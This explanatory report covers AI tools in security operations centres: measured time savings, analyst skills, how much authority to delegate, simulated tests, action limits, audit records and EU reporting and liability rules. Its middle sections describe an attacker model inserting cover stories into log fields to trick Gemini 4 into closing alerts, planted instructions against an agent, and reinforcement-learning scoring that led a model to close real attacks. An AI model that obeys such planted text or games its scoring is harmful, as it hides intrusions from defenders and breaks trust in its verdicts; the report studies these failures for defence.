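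The measured times suggest that the Companion passes this test for some analysts. One of its two heaviest users closed tickets in a median of 9.9 minutes, compared with the 10 to 20 minutes they estimated before they had the tool. The other had a median of 7.6 minutes, compared with an estimate of about 15. The third regular user took 20.6 minutes, compared with an estimate of 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. The measured times include breaks and other work, so the actual working time with the Companion was lower.

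Banstola and colleagues put the time saving at 30 to 50 per cent. This figure relies on the analysts' own estimates of how long they used to take, and people are often poor judges of that. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the Companion and may have picked those it handled well.

In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (February 2026), Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou reported an earlier test that did time both methods. They handled eight real tickets twice, once by hand and once with a first version of the Companion. They give the average time saving as about 40 per cent, though the times they list add up to a saving of 36 per cent. Familiarity with the ticket made a large difference. The tool saved 56 per cent when they had already done the ticket by hand, but only 4 per cent when they used the tool first and did the ticket by hand afterwards. On first attempts,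 tickets took about 16 minutes by hand and 10 with the tool. That is a substantial saving, but it compares four tickets with four different ones, and the people who timed the work had built the tool.

In one case from that test, an alert warned of a possible attack on a database. The tool's first report supported the alert and recommended isolating the computer. The analyst then asked the tool to check the traffic itself, which showed a request for an ordinary image whose file name contained a word that triggers the detection rule. The tool changed its verdict. If the analyst had accepted the first report, the ticket would have taken less time, but someone might have disconnected a working web server.

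Time savings mean little without a measure of the errors that get through, because the quickest way to use any of these tools is to stop checking their output. Analysts sent the Companion a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets. The records don't show whether they checked the other 91 carefully by reading the evidence.

Checking AI output now takes up more of people's time. ISC2's *Rethinking AI Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026) surveyed 856 professionals who use AI at work. Over the past year, 63 per cent had spent more time reviewing its output and 65 per cent had spent more time deciding when to trust it. Hands-on work had fallen for 35 per cent and risen for 32 per cent. These answers don't show whether people get more done, because someone who checks twenty drafts may finish more cases than someone who investigates ten alerts by hand.

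AI also had a mixed effect on work-related stress, reducing it for 48 per cent of respondents and increasing it for 32 per cent. Among those whose stress had increased, 74 per cent had spent more time reviewing AI output, compared with 57 per cent of those whose stress had fallen. Reviewing may be stressful, or unreliable tools may cause both the stress and the extra reviewing.

### Do junior analysts still learn to investigate?

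Junior analysts have traditionally learned by working through routine alerts. An analyst who looks up hundreds of foreign logins like the Manchester clerk's learns over months which records are reliable and what normal travel looks like. If a model reviews the alerts first, a new analyst may see only its conclusions.

Nath and colleagues describe this as a circular dependency, because SOCs need experienced people to supervise the models, but the models are taking over the work that gives people experience. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) quotes a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge that raised the same concern about automation. Bainbridge pointed out that the people overseeing automated systems had learned their skills by doing the job manually, and that later generations would not have that advantage.

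Surveys provide some evidence that junior jobs are changing. The SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reports on a survey of 947 people, most of them security leaders. AI had reduced the time spent on manual analysis at 49 per cent of organisations, and 16 per cent reported cutting staff. Where roles had changed, SOC and security analyst roles were reduced most often. In the ISC2 survey, 56 per cent said AI had reduced the need for entry-level staff, but 53 per cent thought it was creating new kinds of entry-level jobs.

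The loss of skill is still a prediction. The SANS Institute's chief executive, James Lyne, warns that if too few people learn the basics now, the industry will lack senior staff later. That is plausible, but none of these studies compared analysts' unaided skills before and after they started using the tool. Of ISC2's respondents, 37 per cent said AI had reduced hands-on learning at their workplace and 36 per cent said it had not. SANS sells training and ISC2 sells certificates, so both have a commercial interest in concern about skills.

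The university study can't fill this gap because its managers gave the Companion only to analysts who had worked there for at least six months, expecting experienced staff to be better at spotting its mistakes. Every user had therefore already learned to investigate by hand. Even so, one of the heaviest users said towards the end, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." This change of habit could become a problem during an outage, but it doesn't necessarily mean the analyst had lost the ability to investigate without the tool.

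A tool can also help people learn. *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, describes six months in a company's SOC, where two graduate students built tools with the analysts, including one that writes search queries. A month after the students left, two of the three analysts surveyed were still using the tools. One said using them "helps us learn more". This is a single remark from a small group, but such learning is plausible with a tool that shows an analyst how to write a better query.

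The same project showed that much of a SOC's knowledge is unwritten. The query tool needed written examples of how analysts investigate, but the analysts had never recorded most of their methods. They were willing to explain them in conversation, but the writing stalled until the SOC's director required it. Such knowledge mattered at the university too, where the analysts' main advantage over the Companion was knowing what was normal on their own network. A team that stops giving people routine alerts may eventually have nobody who can write this knowledge down or notice when it is out of date.

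A SOC could preserve some of this training by having new analysts investigate a share of alerts before they see the model's report, and then explain any differences. This would slow them down, so the team would lose some of the time it had saved. A study described in the Royal Academy of Engineering's *How AI tools shape expertise in cybersecurity professionals* may provide better evidence of what the analysts would gain. The study draws on interviews with staff at US national laboratories, technology companies and banks about how they maintain their skills as they move from doing the analysis to overseeing it.

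## Which decisions can be delegated, and under what limits?

Current evidence supports letting a model search logs by itself, close low-risk alerts within fixed limits, and perhaps isolate a single laptop. It doesn't support letting a model act alone on important servers or take irreversible steps. The most detailed test is a simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026). When Google's Gemini 4 could close any alert, the closures hid 12 of 39 detected attacks from the analysts. In a redesigned system that limited which alerts it could close, they hid 4 of 255.

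### Three positions

An attack can spread while a team waits for someone to approve the response, but a wrong automatic response can itself cause an outage.

Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, argues for taking AI "off the leash" so that defenders can find and fix threats at machine speed. The case is strongest when the approver is asleep and only one laptop is involved. Approval also becomes a formality if one person has to give it hundreds of times a day. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) notes that companies will soon deploy thousands of agents and that human approval isn't always the recommended safeguard.

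Heather Wilde Renze, a technology executive, argues for human approval in Redmondmag's *Using LLMs in SecOps Without Handing AI the Keys*. A model lacks information about what is normal in a particular organisation, such as a burst of failed logins every Tuesday from an old scheduled job. Renze wants one named person to review the model's proposal and preferably another to approve it, because people read more carefully when their name is on the decision. For serious, irreversible steps, one of the two should not have seen the model's advice. That would help with the problem in Microsoft's trial, where analysts often accepted the agent's wrong "harmless" verdicts.

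The security company Arctic Wolf writes in *The Case for Eyeballs-Near-LLM Usage* that it uses models where somebody will read the output, and prefers conventional software for carrying out a known task. For example, a model turns an analyst's notes about a customer into a structured summary only when the notes change. The analyst can check the summary then, and later investigations reuse it.

The third position is autonomy within fixed limits. Addington and Canale hold it, as does Sasha Slankamenac of the company Dariel in *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (Gibson, 2026). Slankamenac would let an agent isolate one laptop immediately but give it less authority as actions become harder to reverse or affect more systems. Business leaders would decide which processes the agent may interrupt, and would accept that perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of its actions will be wrong and that somebody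 will have to reverse them.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that in most disputes about human oversight, people confuse two arrangements. Under "approved autonomy", a person approves each action. Under "bounded autonomy", the machine acts without approval, but only within a set of reversible, limited actions, and a person can stop it and later checks a sample of what it did. The right arrangement can differ from one action to the next.

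Few people would let a model wipe a server without approval. The disagreement is about containment steps that a team can reverse. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) requires an analyst's signature even for these, whereas Slankamenac thinks waiting for one defeats the purpose of detecting the attack early.

### How much does speed matter?

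The average times in CrowdStrike (2026) and Kohgadai imply that a criminal intruder reaches a second system before an analyst opens the alert. A team that approves every action will therefore often act too late.

Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports a 22-second handover between criminal groups. This is a weaker argument for automatic response, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's software during the break-in, leaving hardly any time to respond between the two. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* also reports that such handovers appeared in only 9 per cent of the 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business.

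Many intrusions are much slower. Mandiant reports that the median time an intruder stayed undetected rose from 11 to 14 days, largely because of espionage and North Korean IT workers who got jobs under false pretences. When an intruder has already been inside for two weeks, waiting another half-hour for approval usually makes little difference.

Even an attack by AI agents may leave people time to respond. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took thousands of actions, but they spread through its internal systems over a weekend. One of the company's remedies was to ensure that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. A SOC that is unstaffed on weekends might gain more from this kind of alerting than from letting its model isolate servers.

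### A model that can close any alert

Canale built a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. The company has 200 staff and 343 devices, and produces about 415,000 log events a day. Canale added 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that resembles them, such as engineers using emergency access during an outage. The simulator labels every event, so the correct answers are known.

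Rules and statistical checks first pick out suspicious events and combine them into alerts. A language model then reads each alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and details such as the job and usual hours of the person involved. It classifies the activity as malicious, harmless or in need of review.

Canale let a language model close any alert that the model called harmless with a stated confidence of at least 0.7. In one two-day run, the stages before the model detected 39 of 73 attacks and raised 32.7 false positives a day. Gemini 4 cut the false positives to 3.3 a day, and the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite cut them to 2.7. But Gemini 4 also closed every alert about 12 of the 39 detected attacks (31 per cent), and Flash-Lite did the same for 17 (44 per cent), so no analyst saw those attacks.

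A SOC could easily mistake this for success, because the share of remaining alerts that were real attacks rose from 57 to 88 per cent. The models also cited only real events, but misjudged what those events meant.

Canale then used another model to play an attacker. It wrote text in fields that an intruder controls, and tried again after seeing each verdict. Direct orders had almost no effect, but cover stories, such as a claim that the activity was authorised maintenance, often worked. Flash-Lite had already closed 19 of 46 cases without any added text. The attacker got it to close 22 per cent of the rest on the first attempt and 56 per cent within eight. Gemini 4 had already closed 4 of 28. The attacker got it to close 17 per cent of the rest on the first attempt, and three further attempts did not raise that figure. Real attackers rarely see the verdict, so the first-attempt figures are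 probably the better guide. Most attempts made the model call the activity malicious.

Canale also trained a small open model, Qwen3 4B, to sort the alerts. After one round of training on labelled examples, it wrongly closed 36 per cent of alerts from attack types it had never seen. Canale then tried reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and the model learns to produce higher-scoring ones. All six runs made the model worse, and it wrongly closed 43 to 86 per cent of those alerts. A second round of training on labelled examples, in place of reinforcement learning, cut the rate to 13 per cent.

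The scoring may explain the harm. The model gained a point for closing a false alarm and lost a point for closing an attack. It gained half a point for sending an attack to review and nothing for sending a false alarm there. If p is the probability that an alert is an attack, closing it scores higher on average when

(1 − p) − p > 0.5p, or p < 40 per cent

A model that learned this rule would close an alert even if it had a one-in-three chance of being an attack. Canale tried a five-point penalty for closing an attack, which lowers the threshold for closing an alert to about a 15 per cent chance of attack. One run improved and another got slightly worse, so the explanation remains unproven. When the training examples covered every attack type, reinforcement learning reduced wrongful closures from 27 to 16 per cent in a single run. A SOC that tested a model only on familiar attacks could therefore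 miss the damage to its handling of unfamiliar ones.

### What automatic containment gains and loses

Canale also simulated a system that acted on the model's verdicts. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes and did 76 reviews a day. The automatic version isolated anything the model classified as malicious with a confidence of at least 0.8, and closed alerts the model classified as harmless. The median containment time fell to 8.9 minutes and the number of reviews fell to six a day, but the system contained only 17 attacks.

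Most of that loss probably came from the alerts the model closed. A SOC could let a model isolate machines without letting it close alerts, but Canale did not test that combination. The human review times in the simulation were also assumptions, so the gain in speed is only an estimate.

Two of the 16 automatic actions each day hit harmless targets, such as an engineer working on an incident. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.95 still left 1.3 wrong actions out of 14 a day. Both error rates are far above the 1 or 2 per cent that Slankamenac would accept.

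Whether one wrong action in eight is tolerable depends on the cost of waiting. Let p be the share of proposed actions that are right, D the extra damage an intruder does while the team waits for approval, and C the cost of a wrong action. If a reviewer would catch every mistake, acting immediately is better on average when

p × D > (1 − p) × C

If one action in eight is wrong, D must be more than a seventh of C. With the earlier example costs (£1,000 for a laptop and £500,000 for a domain controller), the delay would have to cost more than about £140 for the laptop and £71,000 for the domain controller. Real reviewers approve some wrong actions, so waiting is less valuable than calculated here.

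### A policy that decides before the model

Canale's recommended system uses a deterministic policy, a set of fixed rules outside the model, to settle which alerts the model may close:

1. A severe signal from a rule that fires fewer than five times a day goes straight to an analyst. "Severe" means a score of at least 0.9 out of 1.
2. The system combines the other signals into a risk score between 0 and 1. If an alert scores 0.9 or more, it goes to an analyst and the model never sees it.
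3. Gemini 4 reads the remaining alerts and gives a verdict with a confidence level.
4. Ordinary software closes an alert only if Gemini calls it harmless with a confidence of at least 0.9. All the others go to an analyst.

Each new signal raises the risk score according to

new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − weight)

The system gives less weight to signals from rules that fire often. Suppose the Manchester clerk's login from Singapore has a weight of 0.6 and the unfamiliar device a weight of 0.5. Together they give a risk of 0.8, so the model may decide. A new email rule forwarding her invoices, with a weight of 0.5, would raise the risk to 0.9 and send the case to an analyst. The system also passes some of the risk to linked accounts and devices, so one attack often produces several alerts.

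Canale ran this system on three simulated worlds containing 209 attacks, and later on three new ones. The table also shows the results with other models in place of Gemini 4.

| Model | Attacks kept | False positives a day | Attacks left to the model | Erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 61% | 17.8 | – | – |
| Gemini 4 | 61% | 5.8 | 25 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60% | 11.1 | 25 | 1 |
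| Qwen3 4B, one round of training | 54% | 2.2 | 25 | 15 |
| Qwen3 4B, with reinforcement learning | 59% | 7.5 | 25 | 4 |
| Qwen3 4B, two rounds of training | 61% | 10.2 | 25 | 0 |
| Gemini 4, fresh worlds | 57% | 5.8 | 23 | 4 |

In the first three worlds, the earlier stages detected 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached analysts regardless of the model's output. Gemini 4 erased none of the other 25. It closed 109 alerts that contained signs of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. Zero errors in 25 attacks is compatible with a true error rate as high as 11 per cent. In the fresh worlds, Gemini 4 erased 4 of 23 attacks.

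The attacker that used cover stories failed to hide any of the seven attacks it targeted in this system. In two cases it persuaded Gemini 4 to close one alert, but it couldn't affect the other alerts. Seven cases are too few to show that the defence is reliable.

Better detection seems to have done more than the policy to make the model usable, although Canale credits the policy. In one world, Gemini 4 kept 37 per cent of attacks when it read alerts from the simpler detection system and 67 per cent with the improved one, with the same number of false positives. With the improved system, removing the limits on closing would have lost only about four more of the 127 attacks and saved analysts 2.5 false positives a day.

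The policy matters more when the model is bad. Qwen3 4B stated a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, so the confidence threshold never blocked its decisions. After one round of training, it erased 15 of the 25 attacks it was allowed to decide, but the policy kept it from deciding the other 102. A SOC should therefore base its main limit on something the model can't influence, such as the risk score.

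Even that limit depends on good detection rules. The system detected 88 per cent of attacks of the types Canale had used to tune the rules, but only 17 per cent (14 of 81) of the other types. An unfamiliar attack may get a low risk score or no alert, and then the policy can't protect against it.

### How far to trust the simulation

Canale worked alone and wrote the attacks, the harmless activity and the system that had to tell them apart. The code and results are public, so others can check them, but an independent team might have invented attacks that the system handles worse.

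The simulated logs are also unusually complete, and the two-day worlds contain about 49 attacks a day for 200 staff. If a real company had the same false-positive rate but suffered only one attack a week, it would have about a 61 per cent chance of detecting that attack, and its analysts would review about 41 false alarms that week.

Tests on real data were less encouraging. Canale ran the detection systems on 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which included a simulated attack by a red team (testers acting as intruders). When limited to 100 false positives a day, the systems found red-team activity only once. The records came from a single source, but the system is designed to connect several.

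The study's evidence that models can erase attacks is therefore more reliable than its evidence for the thresholds. The models erased attacks even under favourable conditions, and a SOC can't assume that the same thresholds would work on its own network.

### Limits on what an agent may do

Canale's policy governs which alerts a model may close. Addington proposes a system called Agent-Lock that sets similar limits on actions. The agent fills in a form stating the proposed action, the machine or account it would affect, the evidence for it, and how to undo it. Ordinary software compares the form with the organisation's records, then allows the action, blocks it or refers it to a person.

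The software never lets the agent shut down or isolate the most important systems, such as domain controllers, or any machine missing from the records. High-impact actions need evidence from a trusted source, so a browser description that a visitor typed would not be enough. This kind of rule might also have prevented many of the wrong containment actions in OpenSec, where models often acted before checking trusted evidence about the target.

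Agent-Lock also limits how many disruptive actions the agent can take on its own. For example, if the agent takes more than three medium-risk actions within a minute, a person has to decide what happens next. Another rule blocks any series of actions that would cut the SOC off from its monitoring or login systems, even if each action looks harmless by itself.

Addington tested Agent-Lock's checks on individual actions using GPT-4 and 50 invented cases, running each case five times. Without the checks, the agent took a wrong or destructive action in 14 per cent of cases with harmless anomalies and 22 per cent of cases with planted instructions or false evidence. With them, both rates fell to zero, but the share of real threats that the agent handled correctly also fell, from 98 to 94 per cent. The checks added about 54 milliseconds.

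Addington reports that 8 of 10 planted instructions succeeded when the software stopped checking the source of the evidence. Those eight successes would be more than half of the 15 cases in the group, yet the agent with no checks at all failed in only 22 per cent of them. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size. Addington did not test the budgets or the rule about series of actions.

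The paper also proves that a single manipulated log entry can't make the agent disrupt a protected system. This holds because the rule doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning, but only if the list of protected systems is correct. The rule also means that if an intruder really controls a domain controller, a person has to isolate it.

### Permissions, approvals and time limits

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. An agent that writes reports needs to read logs but doesn't need to disable accounts. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) applies this to agents that manage cloud software by letting them read live systems freely, requiring approval for changes, and blocking deletions. Renze suggests delegating compliance reports and alert summaries first and keeping agents away from the systems that control logins.

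Approvals can also be narrow: in the same cloud design, each one covers one exact action and then expires. If an analyst approves isolating the clerk's laptop, the agent can't use that approval for a server, or for the same laptop the next day. The analyst also sees a preview of what would change. If repairs fail repeatedly or don't improve the original problem, the system stops the agent and hands the incident to a person. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a switch that reduces a whole SOC system to basic rule-based logging in under a minute.

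An automatic block can also expire. Suppose an agent blocks the Singapore address for an hour and asks an analyst to confirm. If the address belongs to a customer, the customer regains access when the hour is up, even if nobody answers. An intruder could wait out the block too, so the system should alert someone before a block on a serious threat expires. Expiry also doesn't undo all the damage. Railway's outage continued for hours after Google restored its account.

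Some of these limits have better evidence than others. AIDA, a system by Tsegai and colleagues, required evidence before closing an alert and missed far fewer attacks than common designs, although other changes contributed. Canale tested thresholds for closing alerts, and Addington and Nguyen tested rules about the evidence behind an action, all in small or artificial settings. Nobody appears to have measured whether action budgets or expiring blocks reduce harm in a working SOC.

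Most builders of security agents have not adopted such limits. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, found that only a small fraction of systems include human review or approval. The survey describes full autonomy as reasonable for low-risk analysis and offline reports. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) reviews agents that run networks and IT systems, including two recent studies in which agents carried out changes. It concludes that these studies don't justify broad autonomy on live systems, because both relied on sandboxes and narrow tasks.

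### Authority for common decisions

Reversibility is a useful guide to which decisions can be delegated, but it can mislead when the decision is to close an alert. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture* puts triage among the reversible tasks that need no approval. An analyst can reopen a closed alert, but may not notice the mistake because nobody complains about a wrongly closed alert as they would about a wrongly isolated laptop.

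The table shows how the evidence applies to common decisions. The case for automatically isolating a laptop or disabling an ordinary account is provisional because it relies mainly on the limited disruption these actions cause and on Canale's simulation. Before automating either action, a SOC would have to measure how often its own agent chooses the wrong target.

| Decision | Can the team reverse it? | Cost of an error | Urgency | Authority the evidence supports |
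|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search logs and collect evidence | Nothing to reverse | Low if analysts can see the searches | High | Model alone, with read-only access |
| Write an incident report | Yes, until someone relies on it | Moderate | Low | Model drafts and a person checks the facts |
| Close a low-risk alert | Yes, but few people look again | High if it is an attack | Low | Model alone within tested limits, while people check a random sample without seeing its verdicts |
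| Close a high-risk alert | Yes, but few people look again | Very high | Moderate | Person decides |
| Isolate one laptop | Usually within minutes | Low | High | Model alone if trusted evidence identifies the laptop, with a cap on the number of actions |
| Disable an ordinary account | Usually within minutes | Low to moderate | High | Model alone under the same conditions, except for accounts the business can't interrupt |
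| Block an outside address | Yes | Depends on who uses it | High | Model alone for a limited time, except for protected addresses |
| Disable an administrator's account or isolate a server | Often slowly | High | High | Model prepares the action and a person approves it |
| Isolate a domain controller or block a network gateway | Slowly, with lasting effects | Very high | High | Person decides and acts, and the model has no permission |
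| Wipe a machine or delete data | Often impossible | Very high | Usually low | Two people decide, one of whom has not seen the model's advice |

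## Who is responsible for an automated response, and what do the rules require?

The organisation that uses a security model normally answers to the regulator for what the model does, even if another company built or runs it. EU law can require that organisation to report a serious incident within 24 hours, and a bank may have as little as four hours. The human oversight rules in the EU's AI Act mostly do not apply to security tools, and the official guidance on AI agents is only advice. No court appears to have decided who is liable when a language model wrongly closes an alert.

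### Reconstructing one decision

In a hypothetical case, a company in Antwerp rents out cloud servers, and an outside security firm monitors them with a tool that uses a language model. At 9.33 on Monday 2 March 2026, the model closes an alert about a foreign login to an administrator's account. The following Monday, a customer finds its data for sale, and by 14.00 the company has confirmed the theft. The Belgian authorities ask why nobody investigated the login.

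If the company saved only the word "benign" and a time, it can't explain the decision. It needs a fuller record.

| Question | Record that answers it |
|---|---|
| What did the model see? | The alert, the standing instructions, and every search with its results, including searches that failed or found nothing |
| Which model gave the verdict? | The exact version and settings, and any switch to a fallback model |
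| What did it conclude? | The verdict, the stated confidence, the evidence cited and the time |
| Why could it close the alert? | The rules and thresholds in force that morning, and who set them |
| Who approved or checked it? | The person's name and what they saw, or a note that nobody looked |

Running the alert through the tool again would not fill the gaps. A model's output varies from run to run, the provider may have changed the model, and the SIEM may have deleted some of the logs. If the company asks the model to explain its old verdict, the model generates new text, which may sound convincing even if it doesn't describe what happened on 2 March.

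Approvals need some detail too. A click shows that an analyst accepted the verdict but not whether the analyst looked at the login records.

Storage costs are a poor reason to keep less than the full record of an investigation. If each record takes up one megabyte, a SOC that investigates 100 alerts a day fills about 37 gigabytes a year. Protecting the records costs more, because they contain the same sensitive material as the incident files.

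In NIST's incident response guide, Nelson and colleagues recommend that responders record their actions during an investigation and preserve the integrity and provenance of those records, so that a later reader can tell where they came from and whether anyone has altered them. A model's searches are also investigative actions, so the same advice should apply to them. The account the model uses should not be able to edit the log of those searches.

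### Advice from governments

The NIST guide, finalised in April 2025 (NIST, 2025), is voluntary for private companies unless a contract or regulator requires it. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of more specific advice, the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). The draft covers how to secure AI systems, use AI for defence and resist attacks that use AI.

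Comments on the draft closed on 30 January 2026, and Farmer and Abutouq, in *Cybersecurity Insight*, say the next stage is another public draft. The profile will also be voluntary, but KPMG (2026) points out that regulators might use it as a benchmark for diligence. The Antwerp company could then be asked why it ignored the advice, even though ignoring it broke no rule.

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. The guidance covers both attacks on agents and risks from the agents' own behaviour, according to NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance* page. TechInformed reports that the agencies advise against giving agents broad or unrestricted access and recommend starting with low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data.

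A SOC can hardly follow the last point literally, because security logs are sensitive from the first day, but it can start with read-only access and a few kinds of alert. The tool in the Antwerp case was allowed to close alerts about administrators' accounts, which is hard to call a low-risk task.

TinyFish quotes the agencies as telling organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and tests mature. A SOC can follow this advice and still act on CISA's call for faster containment by automating only the steps it can quickly undo.

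### When the company has to report

Two EU laws set binding deadlines for reporting incidents. NIS2, a directive on the security of important services such as energy, healthcare and cloud computing, takes effect through national laws. DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has applied directly to banks and other financial companies since January 2025, and they report under it instead of NIS2.

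The table applies both laws to the Antwerp timetable. The NIS2 column is for the hosting company. The DORA column is for a hypothetical bank that confirmed the same theft at 14.00 on Monday 9 March, classified it as a major incident at 16.00 and sent its first notification at the deadline.

| Report | NIS2 | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| First | Within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident: Tuesday, 14.00 | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware: Monday, 20.00 |
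| Second | Within 72 hours of becoming aware: Thursday, 14.00 | Within 72 hours of the first notification: Thursday, 20.00 |
| Final | Within a month of the second report | Within a month of the second report or its latest update |

Both deadlines depend on when the company became aware of the incident. Under the European Commission's 2024 rules for cloud providers and some other digital companies, a company counts as aware once an initial assessment gives it "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a significant incident has occurred. The Antwerp company probably did not reach that point on 2 March, because its only assessment had found the login harmless.

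Suppose a model correctly identifies a theft at 3.00 and isolates the server, but nobody reads its message until 8.00. The company might have become aware of the theft at either time. No published decision appears to settle whether a model's conclusion counts as the company's knowledge, so the cautious choice is to count any reporting deadline from 3.00.

Errors in a model-written timeline can cause a missed deadline. Brussels time is one hour ahead of UTC in early March. If the model labels the bank's classification time of 16.00 Brussels time as UTC, the deadline appears to be 21.00 in Brussels instead of 20.00. If it confuses the alert on 2 March with the confirmation on 9 March, the company will seem to have waited a week to report. A wrong start time for the intrusion could also lead the company to warn the wrong customers.

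The staged reports let companies correct early mistakes. But NIS2 treats "false or grossly inaccurate information" in reports as a serious infringement. A single wrong time that the company promptly corrects seems unlikely to qualify, whereas a fabricated account of who reviewed the alert might. Reviewers at Google often found factual errors in model-written summaries, so a person should check the times against the original logs before the company sends anything. Ordinary software can also list the times directly from the logs and leave only the description to the model.

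NIS2 requires companies to take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures, including measures for handling incidents and managing suppliers, and senior managers must approve and oversee them. Missing an attack is not in itself a breach. The Antwerp company would be in a stronger position if it could show that it had tested the tool on past attacks, limited which alerts the tool could close and checked a sample of the alerts it closed. For the most important organisations, national law must allow a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

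Neither NIS2 nor DORA contains a general rule that a person must approve each decision a security tool makes.

### Whether the AI Act requires human oversight

The AI Act's detailed rules on human oversight apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the makers of these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and it explicitly mentions automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to competent people and keep the systems' logs for at least six months.

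High-risk systems include safety components of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply or major cloud services. Recital 55, part of the preamble that helps interpret the Act's articles, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) list excluded examples, including a tool that helps detect unauthorised access and a decoy system that neutralises threats in real time. On this reading, a security tool doesn't become high-risk merely because it acts on its own.

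The draft also limits the infrastructure category to organisations that a member state has designated as critical under a separate directive. The same tool could therefore be high-risk at one electricity company but not at another.

The Antwerp company's tool almost certainly falls outside this category. The status of an agent connected to industrial equipment is less clear. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* help page excludes a tool that monitors a power grid's networks for intruders, but that tool only alerts staff and runs separately from the systems that control the grid. An agent that can disconnect a control computer, by contrast, might cause a power cut by mistake. The Act's definition of a safety component also covers a component whose failure endangers people or property. The cybersecurity exclusion appears only in the preamble.

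The word "solely" is also open to dispute. For example, a tool that looks for both intruders and equipment faults has a purpose besides cybersecurity. The help page is little help here, because it lists one system that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk and a very similar one as not high-risk.

Security tools could also qualify as high-risk by other routes:

- Separate rules cover AI in regulated products such as radio equipment. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) notes that the Commission's draft names cybersecurity systems as potentially within these rules. They apply only if the product also requires an outside safety assessment, so they probably don't reach an ordinary SOC assistant.
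- AI that monitors and evaluates workers can be high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Employment* help page. None of its examples concerns security, but a tool that scores employees' behaviour to find possible data thieves comes closer to this category than one that checks foreign logins.

The European Union's high-risk rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and employment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that infrastructure systems already in use before 2 December 2027 remain exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. Vendors often replace the model inside a security tool, and it is unclear when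 this would end the exemption.

Organisations that use AI, including the Antwerp company, must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whatever the level of risk. Since the July amendment, they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. Training analysts to recognise a model's typical mistakes would be a sensible way to meet this requirement.

The Commission's guidelines are only its interpretation of the Act, and the May 2026 version was a draft for consultation. The Court of Justice of the EU has the final say, and it appears not to have ruled on the exclusion for cybersecurity tools.

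### Customer, vendor and outsourced provider

The Antwerp company can't pass its legal duties to the security firm by contract. DORA makes this explicit for financial companies, which remain fully responsible for compliance when they use outside technology providers, even if a provider files their incident reports. Under NIS2, the hosting company has to report its own significant incidents. The security firm may have separate duties, because NIS2 also covers managed security service providers.

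Compensation depends mainly on the contracts. The business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 made customers responsible for deciding whether an output suited their purpose and whether a person needed to check it. Both companies also generally limited their liability to what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. A SOC that spent $330 a month on model calls could recover at most about $4,000 under such a limit, far less than the cost of a serious breach.

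The "customer" in those terms is often the tool vendor, which buys access to the model and sells the finished tool. The hosting company would then have no contract with the model's developer. It would have to claim against the security firm, which might claim against the tool vendor, and each contract could have its own limit on liability.

Some security companies accept a defined share of the risk. In 2018, CrowdStrike introduced a warranty that paid up to $1 million towards the cost of certain breaches for customers of its fully managed service. Such a warranty is useful, but a customer would need to know whether its conditions cover an attack that the tool detected and then dismissed.

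Lawsuits over security failures suggest how disputes about automated responses might go, although none of those below concerns a language model's decision. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines put its losses at more than $500 million and sued, while CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract capped any liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025, a judge in Georgia allowed Delta to pursue several claims, including gross negligence, which can sometimes override a contractual cap. The ruling did not decide whether CrowdStrike was liable.

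A company and its contractor can disagree about what the contractor was hired to do. Clorox sued Cognizant for $380 million in 2025, alleging that Cognizant's help desk had given an intruder passwords without checking who was asking. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow help-desk service and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. The Antwerp company and its security firm could disagree in the same way about who was supposed to recheck alerts the model had closed.

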